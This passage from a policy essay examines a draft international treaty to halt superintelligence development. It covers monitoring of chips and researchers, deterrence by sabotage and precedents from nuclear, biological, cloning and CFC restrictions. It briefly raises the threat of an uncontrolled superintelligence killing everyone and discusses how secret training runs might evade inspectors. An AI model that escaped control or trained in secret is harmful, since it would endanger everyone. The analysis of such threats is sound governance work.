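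| Interviewing researchers and tracking their jobs | Programmes that kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work | Officials monitor people who have never worked on weapons | Intimidating dissidents or recruiting spies |
| Attacking AI facilities | Sabotage and air strikes against Iran's nuclear programme | Members promise in advance not to retaliate | Attacking a rival on a pretext |

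The American and Chinese vetoes prevent either government from using the Council against the other, but they do much less to protect anyone else. Other treaty members may suggest amendments, but the Council can ignore them. The Council's own amendments take effect as soon as its members agree, so the American and Chinese presidents could together rewrite the treaty for the whole world.

Suppose the technical body classifies a Brazilian university's research as prohibited and Brazil disagrees. Brazil can ask for clarification and then appeal to the Council, but the draft creates no independent court. To leave the agreement, Brazil must give a year's notice and either hand over its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them unusable. Members could still attack its facilities afterwards if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. Scher and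 colleagues acknowledge that these conditions for leaving go beyond the precedents they found.

The vetoes also make the two leading members hard to discipline. A surprise inspection requires the agreement of the whole Council, so China and the United States could each block one on their own territory. If either bombed a foreign data centre, the Council would review whether the attack was necessary, but it apparently could not condemn the attack unless the attacker voted to do so. Scher and colleagues rely instead on each government's spies and satellites, and they would give both governments everything the technical body learns. This should help expose cheating, but it gives a small country no protection when the two governments agree.

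Scher and colleagues tell critics who fear authoritarianism that developing superintelligence without a treaty is more dangerous. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. The treaty would forbid both governments and companies from building superintelligence. Its inspectors could misuse a great deal of information, but they would not have a superintelligence to help them rule.

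Like the case for a national ban, this reply depends on the forecast that one company would otherwise build such a system and keep control of it. The authors mainly fear that nobody will control the system and it will kill everyone. Someone who shares that fear might accept the treaty even if it increased the risk of tyranny.

### Policing chips and policing ideas

A large data centre needs a big building, a lot of electricity and specialised chips that come from a few factories. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

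Research is easier to hide, because a few people might develop a new approach to AI on ordinary computers, and satellites could not detect it. Inspectors would have to learn what scientists were working on and whom they were telling. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies and that about 70,000 people attend the main conferences. Millions more have at least a basic technical knowledge of AI. Officials could perhaps interview the company researchers regularly, but they could not monitor everyone with basic knowledge without watching much of the software industry.

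A government that wanted to stop this research at home could deter most of it, as governments already do with research on chemical weapons. But a treaty between rivals has to work even when a government secretly supports the forbidden project. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to rule out such projects with high confidence would be "extremely scary in itself", even if AI systems did it in a way that protected people's privacy. With less surveillance, each government might assume the other was continuing in secret and do the same. Better methods would then keep reducing the number of chips a secret project needed, which would limit how long the treaty could last.

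*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains how this would make monitoring more intrusive. Peter Barnett, who also co-wrote the treaty, reports estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations to train today, and governments want to monitor every cluster that could train it in two years or less. At first, they would need to monitor clusters of 1,600 or more H100s. The table shows how small a cluster they would later have to find.

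| Fall in compute needed | After one year | After three years | When a single chip is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | 533 chips | 59 chips | 6.7 years |
| 10-fold a year | 160 chips | About 2 chips | 3.2 years |
| 60-fold a year | 27 chips | Less than one chip | 1.8 years |

An effective research ban would slow this decline, and memory limits could prevent very small clusters from training a large model. But governments would face an unpleasant choice between watching researchers closely and eventually searching offices and homes for small groups of chips.

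Developers might also split one training run among many small clusters. Barnett suggests that governments could then lower the cluster size at which monitoring begins, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers. Intelligence agencies could also search for such operations. Each measure would affect people who have nothing to do with AI, since officials can't find suspicious traffic without examining a lot of innocent traffic.

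If somebody had already trained a dangerous model, surveillance would have to expand again to cover how people used AI as well as how they trained it. A developer may need 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but a user may need only a few to run it. The files of the largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody has a reliable way to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone.

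Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid this by acting early. They wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of contributing much to creating superintelligence, so the treaty could let people keep running them. That judgment is harder to defend now that METR has found AI speeding up Anthropic's progress. If existing models can do some of the forbidden research, inspectors who interview only human scientists will miss it. Inspectors would need to read some of what people ask AI systems to do, or at least have software read it.

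Barnett recommends some cheaper preparations that governments could make now, such as requiring new chips to report their location and encouraging small customers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips. These measures would help keep political power in check by making a later halt easier to enforce without surveillance of researchers. But they would also send more business to the few cloud companies that already dominate the market, which could increase market concentration even if governments never imposed the halt.

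### How long a ban can remain unobtrusive

Critics of an indefinite pause fear that this expansion of surveillance would have no natural end. Chips would get cheaper and methods would improve, and any country that broke the agreement could hope to become enormously rich. A world government with a global police force might be the only institution able to enforce the pause for decades under that pressure. Even if the pause eventually ended, the institutions and distrust it had created might remain.

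*Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page accompanying Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that governments already ban dangerous technologies without becoming totalitarian. It says a ban adopted now would barely affect most people, because today's leading models require huge numbers of specialised chips. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that somebody might be able to do serious AI development on a laptop in ten years. But they say this will happen only if governments let chips and algorithms keep improving, and they want governments to stop both kinds of progress.

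Yudkowsky and Soares's reply is convincing for people outside the AI industry. Most people own far fewer than 16 H100s and would never meet an inspector. But under the treaty their institute drafted, a machine learning researcher could face interviews with foreign officials, limits on what to publish and punishment for pursuing banned research. The number of people affected would depend on how broadly officials defined that research, and the treaty lets them change the definition.

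An early ban also stays unobtrusive only if it stops progress. Suppose restrictions on research slowed the annual fall in the compute a project needs from two-thirds or more to 30%. After ten years, a project would still need less than 3% as much compute as at the start. That slowdown would be a remarkable achievement, but inspectors would still have to look for much smaller clusters in the second decade than in the first.

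Carlsmith expects that a broad coalition could control computing power well enough for its members to be reasonably confident in a halt for at least a few years. This would require intrusive inspections of data centres, but not constant monitoring of ordinary people. He doubts that the same measures could sustain a halt for decades. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might not be enough and want governments to be ready for a much longer one. So the more time safety research needs, the stronger the case that enforcement would eventually require a dangerous amount of central power.

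### Deterrence between rival states

Governments might restrain one another without creating a central body. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that no great power would stand by while a rival built an AI that could dominate it. They expected threatened states to sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps bombing its data centres. Each government would hold back because it expected the others to sabotage its project. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

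Rivals that deterred each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects would not need to find a neutral approver, share secrets, agree on a safety standard or give an international official power over their industries. Carlsmith sees an advantage in this, since deterrence could arise from the existing rivalry without a grand agreement. But he thinks it looks dangerously unstable, because it would fail if one country learned to protect its AI projects from sabotage. That country could then build superintelligence while still threatening everyone else's attempts.

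Governments would also have to know when to attack. A nuclear test causes tremors that other countries can detect, but a company might cross the threshold in AI just by continuing a training run for another month. A government that mistook an ordinary commercial model for a bid for domination might start a needless war, while one that waited for proof might act too late. Both sides would want spies inside each other's AI companies, so even a system with no central authority would involve a lot of surveillance.

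Deterrence would spread power among the few countries with strong enough cyber forces or long-range weapons to carry out an attack, and would give very little to the rest. Inside the leading countries, it would strengthen generals and intelligence chiefs. It also provides no way for anyone to build a safer system with other countries' consent. A government that had solved the safety problem would still have to persuade its rivals not to bomb the data centre, which would mean showing them how the system worked and would bring back Carlsmith's problem with secrets.

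The draft treaty also relies on deterrence, since its last resort is an attack. It adds shared limits and inspections that make it clearer what would provoke one. Scher and colleagues also describe alternatives to bombs. The United States and China could install switches that would let each permanently shut down the other's large clusters, or chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. Either measure could make cheating less attractive without killing anyone. But the more hospitals, banks and power companies depended on those chips, the more damage a government could threaten to do in an unrelated dispute.

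### Safeguards for an international body

The draft treaty has elements of the safeguards Carlsmith recommends (independent oversight, expiry dates and transparency), but the United States and China could control most of them.

The Council appoints the head of the technical body, can dismiss them and can veto their decisions, so the body is not independent of the Council. A panel of judges from member states other than the United States and China would be more independent if the judges served long terms and neither superpower could remove them. The panel could rule on whether officials had wrongly prohibited research or whether an attack had been justified. It couldn't physically stop the American or Chinese air force, but the treaty's ban on retaliation applies only to attacks that meet its conditions. If the judges publicly ruled that an attack hadn't met them, other countries would be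 free to impose sanctions.

More oversight bodies could also make enforcement too slow. If five organisations had to approve each inspection, a secret training run might finish before the inspectors arrived. In urgent cases, officials could take reversible actions, such as shutting down a data centre, without prior approval and face an independent review within days. They would still need approval before an irreversible action such as an air strike.

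Expiry dates are a problem for a treaty meant to prevent a race. If everyone knew that the ban would end in 2035, governments might spend 2034 collecting chips and preparing their largest training runs. The draft has no end date. It calls for a conference every three years to review the treaty, but only the Council can amend it, so either leading member could keep a restriction in force indefinitely by refusing to change it. If the restriction expired unless both renewed it, either would have a powerful threat, since it could end the restriction by refusing to renew.

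Governments could reduce both problems by letting the most intrusive powers expire while the ban remained. Permission to interview researchers, for example, might lapse every two years unless a majority of all members renewed it. The limits on large training runs would stay in place, so an expiry date would not start a race. Some cheating might become easier if members refused to renew a power that inspectors needed, but officials would at least have to explain publicly why they needed it.

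Transparency has limits too, because inspectors can't publish a method for training dangerous models cheaply just to prove they were right to suppress it. The draft requires a government that carries out an attack to state the attack's purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The technical body could also publish how many researchers it has interviewed, which countries it has inspected and how often it has refused permission to train a model. Outsiders could then see whether refusals fell mostly on one country's companies, even if they couldn't examine each case. A court with access to secrets could check the cases that looked suspicious.

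Most countries have no frontier AI developer, but they would share the danger if someone else lost control of a superintelligence. If the United States or China built one that it could control, those countries might have to accept whatever terms the owner offered. A monopoly on superintelligence could last longer than a monopoly on a weapon, since its owner might stay ahead in every other technology. Countries without a frontier developer therefore have a strong interest in a treaty that stops both the United States and China from building superintelligence, but much less interest in one that lets those two alone decide when to resume.

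The draft offers these countries some benefits. Members could buy AI chips under supervision, and Scher and colleagues suggest giving governments that need persuading extra help with security or access to computing. But because the Council can withdraw access, it can also use it to control members. Members would be safer if the treaty guaranteed them a minimum share of computing power and let only a court take it away. The Council may add members or invite other countries to its discussions, but the draft doesn't require either.

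A few seats for elected members would give smaller countries a voice, though giving each a full veto would make agreement much harder and could let one government sell its vote. Smaller countries could instead vote as a group on lasting changes to the treaty, while the technical body dealt with emergencies. They could do this without seeing anyone's training methods. Carlsmith's worry about leaks is a reason to limit access to secrets, which can be done without denying other countries a say in the rules.

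Other countries would most need a say when the ban was about to end. Among the possible conditions for lifting restrictions, Scher and colleagues list years of successful safety research, controls on misuse and "a globally-monitored AI development project". They don't specify who would own the project or who would give its AI instructions. If the treaty left these questions open until scientists were ready to build superintelligence, the United States and China would probably settle them alone. Other countries would have more leverage before signing, when the two governments still needed their help to find hidden chips.

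## What earlier restricted technologies show

Nuclear energy offers a precedent for deciding who should own an international AI project. In 1946, some American officials proposed that an international body own and run all dangerous nuclear work. Governments never created that body, but they restricted nuclear technology in other ways, and later restricted biological weapons, human cloning and chemicals that damage the ozone layer. These restrictions differed in who could still develop the technology afterwards and how much power those people gained.

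### The plan for an international owner

The proposal came from a panel that advised the US State Department. David Lilienthal, the head of a government-owned electricity company, chaired it. Its leading scientist was Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, finished in March 1946, called for an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. Only the Authority would have been allowed to mine uranium and thorium, refine them, run plants that could make bomb material or do research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could have done most other research and built safer reactors under the Authority's licence.

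The Authority would have been an authorised developer of the kind Ball describes. The panel wanted one partly because a monopoly makes cheating easier to spot. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other mine breaks the rules, and inspectors don't have to work out whether its owners want the ore for peaceful purposes. A ban on large private clusters of AI chips would make violations easier to spot in the same way. But a ban on everyone, with no authorised operator, would have the same advantage. The panel needed an operator to run the plants because it also wanted electricity and radioactive materials for medicine and industry.

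The panel also thought the Authority should study explosives itself, so that it would be the first to learn if a supposedly safe material turned out to be dangerous. According to a history from the Los Alamos National Laboratory, a body concerned only with enforcement would not have known enough to recognise new threats. This supports Ball's claim that somebody has to continue the forbidden research, even if only to enforce the ban. AI inspectors who had never trained a powerful model might overlook a new way of making one.

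*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also tried to limit the Authority's power. It proposed leaving as much work as possible to countries and companies. A UN body, perhaps the Security Council, would oversee the Authority much as congressional committees oversee American agencies. The most original safeguard was to spread the Authority's plants and stockpiles among several countries. If one government seized those on its territory, the others would have similar plants on theirs, and the report estimated that the government would need at least a year to make enough weapons to affect a war. By contrast, a government that seized a data centre holding a superintelligence might be able to use it the same day. Spreading copies around the world would stop any country from having the only one, but it would also give every host country the chance to seize one.

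The panel made at least one serious technical mistake. It expected the Authority to lend countries "denatured" fuel that they could not turn into bombs, but such fuel is not technically possible, as Zaidi and Dafoe note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). Experts who have to separate safe AI from dangerous AI could make a similar mistake.

Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had chosen as his negotiator, presented a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He wanted swift punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States gave up little until later. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries destroy their atomic bombs within three months and that the veto stay. According to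 the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, he would consider compliance measures only once the bombs were banned. Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. At the end of December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union abstained and could still veto them in the Security Council.

The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the plan as a device for keeping America's atomic monopoly, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. His criticism had some merit, but Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb and would probably have refused a fairer offer too. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the talks. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to Stalin like a threat to Soviet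 security. Many American officials also wanted to keep the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought Soviet industry was too backward to come close to copying it, but the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Nobody set up the Authority, so the episode can't show whether an international monopoly would abuse its power, but it does suggest that governments are unlikely to accept one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites an argument that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Signore Galilei's blog post on superintelligence, *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, has this more modest role, inspecting nuclear sites without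 running them. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) finds no political appetite for even that much in AI. If so, governments are unlikely to create the global monopoly that Ball fears, or to adopt any ban that depends on one.

### The American monopoly

During the talks, the U.S. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act made a new Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all the country's plutonium and enriched uranium, and of every plant that could make enough of either for a bomb. Companies could run the plants under contract but could not own them or patent inventions useful only for weapons. Information about weapons, bomb material and nuclear power was secret unless the Commission released it. Anyone who passed on secrets intending to harm the United States could be sentenced to death if a jury recommended it.

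Congress also tried to limit the Commission's power. The president chose its five members with the Senate's consent and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. The Commission could make bombs only with the president's approval, which he had to renew at least once a year. It had to supply independent researchers with material, though never enough for a weapon. Before licensing any new peaceful use, it had to report to Congress and wait 90 days. It also had to refuse or restrict any licence that might help a private monopoly grow, a rule that a law on AI licensing could copy. But the Act barred licences for activities that produced more bomb material as a by-product, which ruled out the usual kind of power reactor.

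Most of the power over nuclear weapons went to the president. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Truman's administration left almost the whole stockpile with the civilian Atomic Energy Commission because it feared the military might use the weapons too soon. From Eisenhower's presidency onwards, the armed forces held nearly every weapon but still needed the president's authority to use one. A president can order a nuclear attack without approval from Congress or a judge.

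No president has used this power to rule the country by force. But a superintelligence might be able to replace the soldiers and officials a ruler needs, which a bomb can't do. The American record is therefore weaker evidence that a democracy could survive a state monopoly on superintelligence than that it can survive one on a weapon.

The Commission's control of secrets was easier to abuse. In 1954 it took away Oppenheimer's security clearance, citing his character and his links with communists. He had also made enemies by opposing a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer died, the US energy secretary cancelled the decision because the process had been unfair. Since the Commission controlled nearly all American weapons research, a physicist it distrusted had nowhere else to do such work. A state laboratory with the sole right to build superintelligence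 could silence its critics in the same way, without first seizing power.

### Licences for power stations

Congress ended part of the government's monopoly on nuclear technology after eight years. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, explain that officials feared Britain or the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in nuclear power. Private companies had also complained that they could not develop the technology while so much of it was secret. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened much of the technical information to industry and let companies own reactors. A company needed a permit to build a reactor and then a licence to operate it. By August 1955 five companies or groups of companies had announced plans for nuclear plants.

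The Commission let companies build nuclear plants before anyone had shown that nuclear power was safe. It issued a building permit if it had "reasonable assurance" of safety, and left some technical questions for later. A conditional ban on superintelligence could end in the same way, with a government lifting it out of fear of its rivals before scientists agree that the technology is safe.

The 1954 Act let companies build nuclear power stations but not weapons. Congress could separate the two because a power station and a bomb are different machines, even though they can use some of the same materials. A government might find it harder to separate the civilian and military uses of a superintelligence, since one system could design both medicines and weapons.

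The Commission now had to make weapons, promote nuclear power and protect the public from it. Walker and Wellock describe these duties as incompatible within one agency. In 1956 the Commission let a group of electricity companies start building an experimental reactor on Lake Erie, despite the doubts of its own safety advisers. The reactor partly melted down ten years later, though little radiation escaped. Congress did not decide to give safety to a separate regulator until 1974, 28 years after it had created the monopoly. This history supports Carlsmith's advice to separate approval from building, and suggests doing so from the start.

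### The states that kept their weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and most governments have joined it. It lets the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep theirs: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, it may use nuclear power, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty was originally to last 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

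The five countries recognized as nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty are also the permanent members of the Security Council, so any of them can veto sanctions against itself. Treaty members without nuclear weapons have complained for decades that the five have not kept their promise to disarm. India called the treaty discriminatory, never joined and tested a nuclear device in 1974. The treaty is the closest existing parallel to one that would let the United States and China alone decide when to resume work on superintelligence.

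But the five had their weapons before the treaty, and it may have kept many other countries from getting them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Today nine do: the five; India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty; and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. American promises to defend allies and the cost of building a bomb are part of the reason there aren't more. Without these restraints, control of nuclear weapons would be less concentrated, but nuclear war might be more likely.

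The five have also gained less from their weapons than the word "monopoly" suggests. The United States still lost a war in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union lost one in Afghanistan. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can survive an attack and strike back, but they see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop giving its owner an advantage. An official list of states allowed to build superintelligence could therefore concentrate much more power than the Non-Proliferation Treaty did.

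Yudkowsky and Soares's page for *If Anyone Builds It* cites nuclear arms treaties as a precedent for their ban. The governments that wrote those treaties kept their own bombs, while Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to forgo superintelligence too. No great power has a superintelligence yet, so negotiators would not have to start with a list of permitted owners. But great powers rarely promise to forgo a weapon that might decide a war.

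Yudkowsky and Soares's other example, chemical weapons, fits their proposal better. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, requires every member to destroy its chemical weapons and admit inspectors. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in 2023. No country has a right to keep such weapons, although members may hold up to one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for purposes such as testing gas masks. Syrian forces still attacked civilians with chemical weapons after Syria joined in 2013. The great powers also gave up fairly little by accepting the convention, because gas is not very effective against well-equipped troops and they had better weapons.

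### Secret work under a ban

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, also lets nobody make the weapons it bans. Members may keep dangerous germs for medicine and defence. The convention has no inspectors, and a country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

The Soviet Union helped launch the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its own weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Western governments could not prove otherwise. They learned how large the programme was after one of its laboratory directors defected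 to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

Soviet scientists had worked secretly on biological weapons since the 1920s, so their secret work after the ban does not show that the ban caused it. But the United States had ended its own programme in 1969, so Soviet leaders could get far ahead in a field that their main rival had abandoned. A ban on superintelligence with equally weak checks might let whichever government was most willing to cheat get far ahead in the same way.

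The Soviet lead in biological weapons brought little power. A secret weapon can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it, and Soviet leaders could not threaten to use one without admitting that they had broken the treaty. They would also have risked a nuclear response. A secret superintelligence could be much more useful, because its owner could use it without telling anybody. So even if cheating were no more common under an AI treaty, each case could be far more dangerous. But cheating may be easier to detect, because a secret AI project would need large numbers of chips, whereas a biological weapons laboratory can look almost exactly like a vaccine laboratory.

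Permitted work carries risks too. In 2001 somebody mailed letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on vaccines at an American army laboratory. He died before a trial, and a panel of scientists later said that the scientific evidence alone could not settle the matter. If the FBI was right, the attacker got the anthrax through an exemption for defensive research.

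### Bans without a monopoly

Human reproductive cloning is the best example of a technology that people could probably develop but mostly haven't. In 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Dozens of countries then banned cloning babies, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly called for a ban on all human cloning in a nonbinding declaration. The United States still has no federal ban. In 2002 the company Clonaid said that a cloned baby had been born, but it never produced evidence, and nobody has made a credible claim since.

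Governments that banned human reproductive cloning didn't need to authorise any laboratory to do it. Scientists could keep cloning animals, and in Britain they could get a licence to clone human embryos for research, as long as they never implanted one in a womb. Implantation is a separate act that a doctor can't do by accident. AI training may have no such clear step between permitted research and building superintelligence.

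Weak demand probably did as much as the law to prevent human cloning. Infertile couples have other ways to have children. Dolly the sheep was the only success in 277 attempts, and parents would have had to accept a similar risk of miscarriage or disability. A cloned soldier would take about 18 years to grow up and would be no more obedient than anyone else. Demand for AI is much stronger, and companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it. One person can also break a rule that nearly all scientists support. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. His experiment harmed few people, but a single violation of a ban on superintelligence might affect everybody.

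Ozone-depleting chemicals were already part of a large industry when governments restricted them. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Governments agreed to cut production under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and later agreed to phase the chemicals out. Every UN member state has joined, and production of the controlled chemicals has fallen by about 99%.

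Several things made it easier to restrict CFCs. Companies could develop substitutes, and DuPont, the largest producer, came to support international limits after years of opposing regulation. Developing countries had more time to comply and received money to help them switch. Members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside it, which gave those countries a reason to join. Scientists could also detect violations by measuring CFCs in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell.

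Governments did favour existing producers for a time. The US Environmental Protection Agency divided a shrinking CFC production quota among the companies that had made the chemicals in 1986. As supplies fell, those companies could charge more, and newcomers could not undercut them. Congress taxed CFCs from 1990, which recovered some of the extra profit for the public. The companies' advantage ended when CFCs were phased out. Under a freeze on AI, the leading companies' advantage would be less likely to end on its own, because they would still have a product to sell.

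### The cases compared

| Restriction | Permanent or conditional | Who could still build | Verification | Military value | Resulting concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International ownership plan, 1946 | Permanent, though experts could move the line | An international Authority | Ownership of mines and plants, with inspections | Very high | None, because governments never adopted it |
| US Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | No end date, but Congress could change it | A government commission and its contractors | Government ownership, inspections and security checks | Very high | The president controlled the weapons |
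| US Atomic Energy Act, 1954 | Conditional on a licence for each plant | Licensed companies for power, the government for weapons | Safety reviews and inspections | Very high for weapons, low for power | Several companies in nuclear power; no change for weapons |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 years at first, indefinite since 1995 | Five recognised states | International inspections of the other members | Very high | Nine states have weapons, four of them outside the treaty |
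| Biological Weapons Convention | Permanent | Nobody, apart from defensive research | No inspectors | Uncertain | A secret Soviet lead that brought little power |
| Human cloning bans | Mostly permanent | Nobody where a ban applies | National laws and medical regulators | None | None |
| Montreal Protocol | Permanent, after a phase-out | Existing producers, in shrinking amounts | Reporting, trade controls and air samples | Very low | Temporary gains for existing producers |

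Superintelligence is most like nuclear weapons in its military value and its need for scarce equipment that inspectors could look for. But private companies lead AI development, much of the science is public, and AI is already worth far more to the economy than nuclear energy was in the 1940s, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out. *Silicon Sovereigns* adds that atomic bombs are expensive to build and difficult to hide, and predicts that military AI will be neither. That is not yet true of the largest training runs, but it becomes more plausible as developers need fewer chips.

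Another problem AI shares with biological weapons is that researchers use much of the same knowledge for permitted and forbidden work. A ban on superintelligence, like a ban on cloning, could come before anyone had made the forbidden thing. AI chips, like CFCs, come from a small number of producers. If the signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence are right about the danger, uncontrolled development would also harm everybody, including the country responsible, as ozone loss did. AI tools might serve as a substitute for superintelligence, as new coolants did for CFCs, but a coolant only has to keep food cold, while a weaker AI might have to compete with a stronger one.

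Under the six restrictions that took effect, nobody still allowed to build the technology used it to seize control of their own country. But six cases are too few to rule out a substantial risk. Even if each case independently had a 39% chance of ending in such a seizure, there would be about a one in 20 chance of seeing none. The evidence is weaker still because the cases were not independent. The Cold War, dominated by the same two governments throughout, shaped all four cases that involved weapons or nuclear power.

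The features in the table also tend to occur together. Governments kept a monopoly or an official list of owners for the technology with the most military value, but not for those whose military value was low or doubtful. There are too few cases to tell whether military value caused this difference, or whether scarce uranium, weak demand or good substitutes mattered more. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that even the long negotiations of the 1940s are a single observation, which one large shock could have changed. They recommend studying how officials formed beliefs and made decisions, and giving less weight to the outcome.
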